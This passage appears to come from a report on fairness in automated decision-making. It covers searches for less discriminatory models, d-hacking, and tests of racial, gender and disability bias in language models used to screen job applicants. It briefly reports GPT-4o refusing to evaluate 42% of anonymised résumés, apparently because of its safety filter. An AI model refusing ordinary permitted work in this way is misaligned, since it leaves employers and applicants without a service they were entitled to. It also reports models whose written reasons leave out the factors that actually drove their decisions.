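Finding the least discriminatory model is much harder than finding one that is less discriminatory than the current model. Suppose a model can distinguish 40 types of applicant and must accept or reject each type. Each decision affects both the gap and the utility, and there are more than a trillion possible combinations. Laufer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They also show that a developer who knows the population's true probabilities can get within any chosen margin of the smallest gap in a reasonable time. Computational difficulty is therefore little excuse for missing a large improvement,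 though a company may still lack the data. For linear models, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a method that either finds a less discriminatory model within set limits on the error rates or proves that none exists.

Laufer and colleagues also tested a much simpler search. They retrained a model 100 times on random resamples of its training data, picked the version with the smallest gap between men and women, and evaluated it on data not used for training or selection. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100.

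| Data and model | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Income, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Income, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Income, random forest | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| German credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.001 |
| German credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.006 |
| German credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.003 |

The gap fell significantly for all three models on the income data. Only the random forest, which averages many decision trees, also became significantly more useful, while logistic regression became significantly less useful. None of the changes on the German data was significant, partly because it has only 1,000 records and the gap was already small.

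This search uses group membership only to compare finished models, so it may be easier to defend legally than training a model to reduce the gap, but it is less effective. Dai and colleagues found that models picked at random from those with nearly equal accuracy were far less fair than the fairest one, and that repeated random sampling worked well on some datasets and poorly on others.

A developer also has to decide when to stop. Hays and colleagues multiply the largest possible improvement by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. After t models, with confidence 1 − α, that limit is

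1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

After 100 models, training one more will narrow the smallest gap so far by at most 7.4% on average, with 95% confidence. If that gap is five percentage points, the limit is 0.37 points. After 1,000 models, the limit for the same gap is 0.05 points. The developer can stop once the limit falls below the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of training another model.

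In their experiments, the actual gain per additional model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Training cost a tiny fraction of a cent per model, though larger models would cost more. The calculation covers only one way of generating models, so a developer could still find improvements by changing the features or the label.

### Why improvements can vanish on new data

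Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap favours models whose gaps looked small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points, and the test has about 500 people in each group, so each measured gap has a standard error of about three points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 2.5 points on average, but the chosen model's gap on new data would be about ten. In practice the models share the same test data, so their errors are partly correlated and the smallest measured gap understates the true gap by less.

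In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until a result looks significant. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to reduce the gap between men and women, with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1%, about twice that of any other type, but on one division its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A careless developer who saw that result could choose logistic regression by mistake, and a dishonest one could report only that division.

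A change in the population can undo an improvement too. When Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from one area of Boston, its gap was 8.7% there and 30.6% in another area. They recommend that developers repeat fairness tests across several splits of the data, document every analysis and register their tests in advance. A developer should also set aside some data for a final check on the chosen model.

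Someone suing a company could exploit the same weakness. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that accepts all the successful applicants in the company's development data and no others, but accepts everyone who applied later. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no gap among the later applicants, but it would be useless to the company. They argue that courts should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. A simple model deserves more trust than a complex one with the same results, because it is less likely to have memorised the data.

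A company can also discard a good model in good faith. On the German credit data, the model with the smallest gap in the selection test was the best of the 100 on new data less than 2% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising companies for testing and rejecting a model that later proves fairer.

### Evidence from public policy

The best-known evidence that the cost can be negligible comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They examined four ways of allocating scarce help:

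- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- a hypothetical service for American teachers whose crowdfunding requests might fail.

In each case the programme could help only a fixed number of people or projects. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that the list of those selected included the same share of those in need from each group, then tested the thresholds on later data. Before this correction, the share of those in need that the models identified was 50% larger in one group than in another in the Kansas programme, and as much as 250% larger in El Salvador. Afterwards the gaps were much smaller, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases.

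They suggest that short lists help explain the result. Suppose the lowest-ranked person on a list of 500 has a 50% chance of needing help, and the next person from another group has a 48% chance. Making 40 replacements with that same difference would lose fewer than one correct selection on average. On a longer list, an organisation may have to make more replacements to close the same gap. Accuracy could also fall further if the model predicts much less well for one group.

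Three of the four cases came from projects with public agencies. Testing on later data guards against the luck described above. The result still covers only one criterion, and it depends on setting different thresholds for different groups, which American employers generally can't do by race or sex.

### Costs that no search can remove

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves three limits on how equal a model's average errors can be across two groups, measuring inequality by the ratio of those errors.

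The first limit comes from uncertainty. Let e be the lowest error rate that any model could achieve in the harder group, and r the other group's error rate divided by the harder group's. If r is at most 1, then

overall error ≥ r × e.

The invented tool misclassifies 30% of people in A and 18% in B. If no tool could have an error rate below 30% in A, equal error rates (r = 1) would require an overall error rate of at least 30%, up from 24%. The equalized odds adjustment in the earlier example of levelling down raised the overall error rate by the same amount.

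This doesn't contradict the theorem of Laufer and colleagues, because it is about selection rates. A model can select two groups equally often and still be wrong about them at different rates, as the alternative tool is.

Than's second limit comes from finite samples. Even if a perfect model exists, no training method can guarantee a low error ratio for every possible population, and very strict limits on the ratio may require exponentially more data. His lower bound on the expected ratio is 1/4, while equal errors would give a ratio of 1, so the bound rules out a guarantee of near-zero error in one group but doesn't prove that the groups' errors must differ. It is also a worst-case result, and an organisation with plenty of records from each group may do far better.

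The third limit comes from the type of model. If a model cannot represent the pattern in one group, as with the shared slope earlier, more data will not help. A more flexible model could remove the resulting inequality, but not the uncertainty behind the first limit.

### When the labels misstate the cost

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the earlier example of uneven recording, investigators detected 240 of the 300 people who had committed fraud in group C and 150 of the 300 in group D. Two possible tools compare as follows:

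| | People flagged, C and D | Mistakes according to the records | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the detected cases | 240, 150 | 0 | 210 |
| Flags everyone who committed fraud | 300, 300 | 210 | 0 |

Moving from the first tool to the second closes a gap of nine percentage points. Accuracy measured against the records falls by 10.5 points, but actual accuracy rises by 10.5 points. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false when researchers measure both on data they believe to be biased.

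In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested how reducing bias affects accuracy, using a dataset of 856 students labelled with both people's predictions of how they would do at school and their actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased, and applied various corrections. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions, but fairness and accuracy tended to improve together when measured against the actual results.

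One small dataset can't show how often this happens, and school results may also contain some bias. But if the groups' base rates do differ, as in A and B, a drop in measured accuracy is a real loss.

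## Reducing bias in language models that judge people

An employer that screens applicants with a language model usually can't apply the corrections described so far, because it did not train the model and may see only a yes or no. It can still change the model's instructions or remove details from the applicants' files. Someone with access to the model can also train it further or edit its internal values while it runs. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on hiring, and mostly against the attribute effect, where a decision changes with a person's race or sex even though the rest of the file stays the same.

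### Paired-file tests

A paired-file test directly measures how a signal of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a club, changes a language model's answers. The researcher makes two versions of one résumé that differ only in that signal and compares the model's answers. Economists developed the method by sending matched applications to real employers. The test needs no data on who would have done the job well, so errors in such data can't distort the result, but it also can't show whether the model chooses good candidates.

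Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. In the name-swapping experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is the gap of 2.12 percentage points mentioned earlier. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. With b and c for the two counts,

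χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 = 186.

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. A model may give different answers when given the same file twice, so *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses the variation between repeated runs as a baseline for judging the effect of a group signal.

The measured bias depends on how a file signals a person's sex and background. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) found stronger effects when the file stated them than when only a name suggested them. Real résumés often contain several signals. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.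 The male versions got average estimates that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher across all ten combinations of model and role.

Part of that difference came from words the researchers had added, including adjectives such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with four models, male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

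Testing one kind of decision can also miss bias in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation whether to hire a candidate and, separately, how much to pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most of them offered women lower pay.

Some employers may ask a model to choose between two candidates. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested six models on pairs of equally qualified candidates and found that all six tended to pick whoever came first. Their main runs always listed the candidate from the privileged group first, which made models look biased towards that group. When the researchers reversed the order and averaged the results from both orders, the models leaned towards the candidate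 from the marginalised group. Anyone who compares candidates this way should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

A paired-file test also misses some disparities by design. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a group signal into a résumé breaks the signal's natural links with the rest of the file. Suppose a model gives a lot of credit for unpaid internships, which fewer applicants from poorer families can afford to take. Swapping the names would not reveal the resulting disparity, because both versions list the same internships.

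### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The others were a warning against both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long explanation of why only job-related evidence should count.

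The instructions worked in a simple test that gave the models little more than a résumé. The average gap between Black and White applicants was at most about two percentage points in four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and close to zero in the commercial models.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from two to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, although the anti-bias instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of six to nine points. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top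 10%.

The gaps, averaged over the four instructions, reached 12 points in some settings. The models consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and never mentioned race or gender in their written reasons. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the language about diversity on Meta's page that could have explained this direction. The models also favoured the same groups when given details from General Motors and Palantir.

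The simple test may have looked reassuring partly because the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few borderline cases for a preference to affect. With realistic details, Mistral accepted 40% and Gemma-3 12B accepted 54%. Employers that want to know how a model will behave should therefore test it with their own prompt and acceptance rate.

Later studies also found that instructions help unreliably:

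- Huijzer and Chen worked with the Dutch benefits agency UWV on yes-or-no decisions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, covering matters such as loans, visas and job offers. Their best prompt combined equality rules, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. It cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average.
- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, scored Japanese résumés with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An instruction to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and in Llama 3.3 the preference for women became slightly stronger.
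- Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared several debiasing prompts on older open models. They used questions about whom a pronoun refers to and general question answering instead of hiring. A prompt that stated the opposite of common stereotypes reduced the average gap in Llama 3 8B from 28 points to nine, but no prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

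Some instructions increased bias. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) examines how four models explain mortgage decisions when the same application comes from different neighbourhoods. With the ordinary prompt, models gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations of model, state and group. With a prompt based on fair-lending law, they did so in 35. A vague reason disadvantages applicants because it gives them nothing to correct before they apply again.

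Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reduce bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of hiring in Singapore, brief explanations slightly increased the average disparity between groups. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons lowered hiring rates by up to 40% without consistently reducing bias.

A model's answer can depend on whether the prompt asks what is likely to happen or what should happen. Bhargava and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 two candidates for a technician's job who differed only in race. The model named the White candidate when asked who was likely to be picked, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should be picked. An employer that asks a model to predict whom a manager would hire may therefore get an answer that reflects the manager's prejudice.

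### Removing names from the file

An employer can delete candidates' names if telling the model to ignore them doesn't work. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic privacy filter to replace every name with a neutral marker, and the preference for women almost disappeared. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the filtered résumés, apparently because the marker triggered the model's safety filter. Other software might avoid that problem.

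Deleting names works less well when other details reveal an applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. In the Singapore study, anonymised résumés still contained such clues, including languages and hobbies. An employer could delete these details as well, but would lose relevant information when a job requires the language or the degree.

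### What alignment training does to hiring decisions

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and match human preferences, a stage known as alignment or post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) measured how this stage affects hiring decisions, using 29 models and 177 American occupations.

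For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with varying education, experience and skills. Every résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not, with these attributes stated openly. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two different candidates. Because the candidates also differed in their qualifications, a regression could estimate how much weight each factor had:

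log(P(select i)/P(select j)) = sum of (weight × difference between i and j).

Across the 20 aligned models, the weights were +0.119 for being female, +0.079 for being Black and −0.066 for being disabled. A year of education had a weight of 0.122, so being female helped about as much as one more year. Being Black helped about as much as eight more months of education, and being disabled hurt as much as having six to seven months less. A weight of 0.119 means that the models would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. The effects added up, so the models would choose a Black woman over an otherwise identical White man about 55 times in 100.

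Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their unaligned versions to isolate the effect of alignment. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how often a model would choose the named candidate over an otherwise identical one, and how many months of work experience would have the same effect.

| Candidate | Chosen per 100, before alignment | Chosen per 100, after | Equivalent experience, before | Equivalent experience, after | Growth in the weight |
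|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6 | 53.2 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months | 396% |
| Black, against White | 50.5 | 52.4 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months | 413% |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1 | 47.8 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months | 152% |

The percentages in the last column are large mainly because the original weights were tiny. Before alignment, the models chose almost at random and gave little weight to qualifications either. Alignment increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%, which is slightly less than it increased the weights on sex and race but more than it increased the weight on disability. Disabled candidates therefore lose more often after alignment, but they need less extra experience to compensate. Which comparison matters depends on whether an employer is choosing between similar candidates or very different ones.

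The matched pairs are strong evidence that the later training causes these changes, because the models in each pair share the same design and, in nearly every case, the same starting model. But they don't show which part of that training is responsible. The researchers looked for a possible explanation in the safety examples used to train Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Examples that argued for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This is consistent with the weaker treatment of disability, but nobody has yet retrained a model with more such examples to see whether the penalty shrinks.

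Wang and colleagues also compared the models with human employers, using a summary of 169 experiments with matched applications from 2005 to 2020.

| Positive responses compared with the other group | Human employers | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because employers in those experiments could reply to any number of applicants, while the models had to choose one of two. The human figure also varies between studies. In the experiment on large American firms by Kline and colleagues, Black applicants got only about 9% fewer positive responses. The evidence that employers and models lean in different directions on race is stronger than the evidence for how far apart they are.

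Alignment can change a model's hiring choices without removing its earlier stereotypes. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after instruction training and found almost the same associations between occupations and gender. Their task was to identify which worker a pronoun referred to, which differs from choosing whom to hire, so a model may still associate carpenters with men yet prefer a woman who applies for a carpentry job.

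Developers can also train language models for fairness directly. During alignment, a reward model often scores the language model's answers, and training reinforces the ones with high scores. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train the reward model under a fairness constraint such as demographic parity or equalized odds. They prove that the reward model's fairness carries over to the language model, with some loss of accuracy, and report much less bias on several benchmarks without a loss of quality. *BiasGRPO* (2026) instead builds a reward model for bias and reinforces answers that score higher than others to the same prompt. Both approaches need tests with realistic job details, because Karvonen and Marks could infer little about a harder setting from a good result in a simple one.

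### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with activation editing, which changes the model's internal values while it reads a file. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. Models often represent an attribute such as gender along a particular direction in these numbers. The edit works in four steps, which the researchers carried out in every layer:

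1. Run the model on texts about each of two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that naturally variable numbers don't dominate. Scale the result to length one to get the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
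4. When the model reads a real file, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and both numbers vary equally. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, and their midpoint is 4.5. One version of a résumé produces the activation (6, 3), which lies at 6 along u, and the other produces (4.2, 0.6), which lies at 3. The edit moves both to (5.1, 1.8), so the rest of the model receives the same activation for both versions at that point.

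The researchers found the directions for race and gender using short artificial texts, then applied them to real résumés. In all four open models, the remaining gap was typically under one point and always below 2.5, even with company details and strict selection. The edit also worked when the applicant's college was the only hint of their race. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by about half in two smaller models, but Karvonen and Marks note that it carried over poorly to new prompts.

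The costs varied between models. MMLU is a standard exam of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates below come from the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Share of applicants accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 40%, 33% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 80%, 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83%, 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 54%, 67% |

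The result for Gemma-3 12B is hard to reconcile with Karvonen and Marks's view that the changes in acceptance came mainly from correcting bias. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White applicants would raise the overall rate by about six points, but the rate rose by more than 13. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust the model's instructions afterwards. The effect on the quality of selection is unknown, because MMLU doesn't test hiring and the study had no record of how well applicants would have done the job.

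Activation editing also requires access to the model's internals. An employer that uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't do it, though the company that runs the model could. Whoever does the editing must also know in advance which attribute to target. Karvonen and Marks edited only a Black–White direction and a male–female one, so their edits would probably not remove the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

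A single direction may also fail to capture the attribute fully. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several edits meant to switch the gender represented in Llama-2-7B's activations. Before any edit, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time. After three simpler edits, this rose to between 89% and 99%, although the model's next words mostly matched the new gender. A more flexible edit reduced it to 63% but also removed some information about the person's profession. These edits pushed activations towards the other gender instead of to a midpoint, so the figures don't apply directly to hiring, but they show that a model's output can change as intended while the original information remains in its activations.

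The remaining information matters only if later layers use it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced those rates differed. With a different prompt, such a difference might affect hiring rates. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a way to check whether later layers use this kind of information, by adding the average difference in activations between two groups to the activations for an individual credit application and counting how many decisions change.

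### Models released in 2026

Most of the evidence above comes from older models. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in Wang and colleagues' study are from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation. The few tests of 2026 models give mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from Gao and colleagues, who found no clear preference by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. By contrast, GPT-3.5 had favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the other 11 models with gender results favoured women. However, the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning and used a single short prompt without a company description, so their test resembles the simple one that earlier models also passed.

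Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored women higher than men in the Japanese study, and only GPT-4o favoured women more strongly. Bhargava and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and all three tended to pick the marginalised candidate when they had to choose between equal candidates. Newer Claude and GPT models already existed, but the researchers used them only to classify the answers. None of these studies tried activation editing on a model from 2026.

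### When the gap favours disadvantaged groups

Most of the remedies above are meant to produce equal treatment. By that standard, an edit that cuts an 11-point advantage for Black applicants to one point is a success. Gao and colleagues likewise consider a preference in either direction unfair. Equal treatment also fits American employment law, which protects white and male applicants as well.

Bhargava and colleagues also adopt equal treatment for their test but acknowledge that others reject it. Supporters of affirmative action may think a tie should go to the candidate from the marginalised group. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, could agree. But the preferences in these models go beyond breaking ties. Wang and colleagues estimate that being female could outweigh most of a year's difference in education.

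A more practical defence is that the models might offset discrimination elsewhere. If managers respond less often to Black applicants, a screening model that favours those applicants could bring the final result closer to equality, but the two biases would rarely match. Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, while the models' preferences appear across developers and occupations. The size of the preference also changes with incidental details, such as how the company describes its culture. An employer that wants to compensate for past exclusion would do better to choose a policy it can defend in court.

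The bias doesn't favour disadvantaged groups consistently enough to support a general defence of it. Models that favour women in hiring may still suggest lower pay for them, and disabled candidates lose out even where women and Black candidates gain. An average over all disadvantaged groups could hide both problems. For disabled candidates, even a selection gap of zero may not be enough, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which a paired-file test of selection doesn't check.

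## Explaining decisions and looking inside the model

A paired-file test can show that a model treats two applicants differently, but not why. An explanation should help answer that, and several laws give people a right to one. Explanations come from four sources, which differ in what they can show about bias.

| Source | What it describes | What it can show about bias |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The calculation itself | How much each feature, including a protected attribute, changes the score |
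| Scores assigned to features afterwards | An estimate of each feature's contribution | Which features deserve a closer look |
| Reasons a language model writes | The model's own text about its answer | Bias that the text happens to mention |
| Analysis of a language model's internals | Patterns in its activations | Associations with a group that may or may not affect decisions |

### Models simple enough to read

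Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, present the explainable boosting machine, a model designed for people to read. It learns one curve per feature and adds up the heights of the curves for each person. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where β₀ is a starting value and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at the person's value of the first feature. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50% and rises with p.

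The training algorithm builds each curve from small decision trees that use only that feature. It cycles through the features many times and changes each curve slightly on every pass, so the order of the features makes little difference. Developers often shift the curves so that each averages zero over the population, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains. A positive height then means the feature raises a person's score compared with the average.

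Suppose a benefit agency's model starts at −0.40. A claimant's previous overpayment adds 1.00, living in a certain district adds 0.25, and a long work history subtracts 0.45. The total is 0.40, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Living elsewhere subtracts 0.25 instead, so the same claimant at an address outside the district would score 47.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the agency would investigate the claimant at the first address but not at the second.

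A reader of this model can see the effect of the district but not the reason for it. In the earlier example of deleting the protected attribute, the district predicted the outcome only because 80% of group A and 20% of group B lived there. The curve would look the same if the district mattered for some other reason.

An auditor who knows people's groups can also calculate how much each feature adds to the gap in average log-odds, because the contributions add up. The district contributes 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average in A and −0.15 in B, so it accounts for 0.30 of the gap. Suppose a previous overpayment adds 1.00 and its absence subtracts 0.67, and 60% of people in A and 20% in B have one. That feature accounts for 0.67 of the gap, more than twice as much as the district. Using it may still be easier to defend than using the district if it predicts fraud equally well in both groups.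 The auditor can calculate the size of each effect from the model, but someone has to decide whether the effect is justified.

An explainable boosting machine can also include terms for pairs of features, such as sex and care obligations together. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) points out that a feature's contribution can move between its own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction, unless the developer applies a correction called purification. Without that correction, the curve for sex could be flat even though sex affected the predictions through a pair term.

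Because Austria's job-seeker model was readable, anyone could see from its published coefficients that it lowered women's scores. Amsterdam also chose a readable model for its welfare checks. But reading a model does not expose a faulty label. A readable model that predicted health costs would have understated Black patients' needs just as the commercial algorithm did.

### Scores assigned to features afterwards

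Many models, such as those that combine thousands of decision trees, are too complicated to read. An analyst can still estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular score. One popular method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The widely used program SHAP applies them to models.

To calculate Shapley values, an analyst starts from the model's average score and reveals a person's features one at a time, noting how the score changes. The change from revealing a feature can depend on the order, so the feature's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. Suppose the average score is 40%. One claimant's score is 60% with only the previous overpayment revealed, 50% with only the district revealed, and 80% with both.

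| Order | Change from overpayment | Change from district |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment first | 60 − 40 = 20 points | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| District first | 80 − 50 = 30 points | 50 − 40 = 10 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 points | 15 points |

The two values add up to the 40 points between the average score and the claimant's score.

Scoring an incomplete file is difficult because the model needs a value for every feature. The analyst has to fill in the features not yet revealed, drawing values either from the whole population or only from people who have the same values for the revealed features. The two approaches give the same result when features are unrelated, but can give different results when they are correlated.

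Take a model that ignores the district. It scores people with a previous overpayment at 70% and everyone else at 20%. Half the population lives in the district, where 80% of people have an overpayment, compared with 20% elsewhere. The average score is therefore 45%. For a district resident with an overpayment, the results are:

| Where the missing values come from | Score with only the district revealed | Value for overpayment | Value for district |
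|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 45% | 25 points | 0 points |
| People who share the revealed features | 60% | 17.5 points | 7.5 points |

Both figures are correct. The first row shows zero because the calculation never uses the district, while the second shows 7.5 points because knowing a person's district helps to predict their score.

Neither approach settles whether a model discriminates. If a developer has removed race from the data, the first approach gives race a value of zero, even if other features closely predict it. The second can give race a large value even if every feature in the model is relevant to the decision. Explanations produced after the fact can therefore mislead an auditor who treats them as a description of how the model works.

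### Whether high-stakes decisions need readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not use models that people can't understand for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in.

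An explanation of a model may rely on different features than the model does, even if their predictions agree almost everywhere. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An analyst could try to explain such a model by fitting a second one that reproduces its predictions fairly well from race. The analyst would then attribute a defendant's high score to being Black, although the original model does not use race.

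Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term may have picked up effects of age or criminal history that a linear model could not fit. This is a strong objection to the claim that COMPAS depended on race, but it does not affect ProPublica's finding of unequal false positive rates, which came from counting defendants and does not depend on any theory of how the score works.

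Complexity also causes practical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, so if staff mistyped 1% of them, most forms would contain at least one mistake. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They could see the omission in a readable model.

Rudin argues that interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as unreadable ones when the data is a table of meaningful features, which weakens the usual defence of unreadable models. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another. Interpreting the results helped more, because it led the researchers to errors in the data. Rudin thinks the main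 obstacle to using interpretable models is commercial, since a company cannot easily charge for a rule that anyone can copy.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Nori and colleagues, who developed software for explainable boosting machines, report an AUC of 0.928 on income data, equal to the best of four other models. On credit card fraud, their model scored 0.975 and the best alternative scored 0.981. They trained every model with its default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

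*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) answers Rudin more directly. In its tests, the unreadable model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model had 0.900. A predictor built from the unreadable model's SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The researchers conclude that an organisation can keep the more accurate model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown. But a high AUC only shows that the explanations contain much of the information needed to predict the outcome. The second model in Rudin's example, which uses race instead of age and history, could pass the same test.

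*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges that profound pessimism about after-the-fact explanations is widespread in medicine and beyond. One objection it lists is that the explanations can themselves be biased, which makes bias in the underlying model harder to find.

For records in a table, Rudin's position is a sensible default, and a developer who wants to use an unreadable model should first show how much accuracy it adds. Her position is much harder to follow when the records are free text. An employer that wants software to judge whole CVs will probably use a language model, which has no curves to read.

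### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find any bias there. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for influences that the reasoning leaves out:

1. They sort the files into ten clusters and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 files and proposes attributes that might affect decisions.
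2. They discard any attribute that the tested model routinely gives as a reason.
3. For each remaining attribute, a language model writes two versions of a file, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it. Another model rejects attributes whose versions also differ in other ways.
4. The tested model decides on both versions. McNemar's test compares the decisions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of attributes. The test begins with 20 files per cluster and doubles that number at each stage.
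5. Where the two decisions differ, a further model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute. If it does so in no more than 30% of these cases, the attribute counts as an unstated influence.

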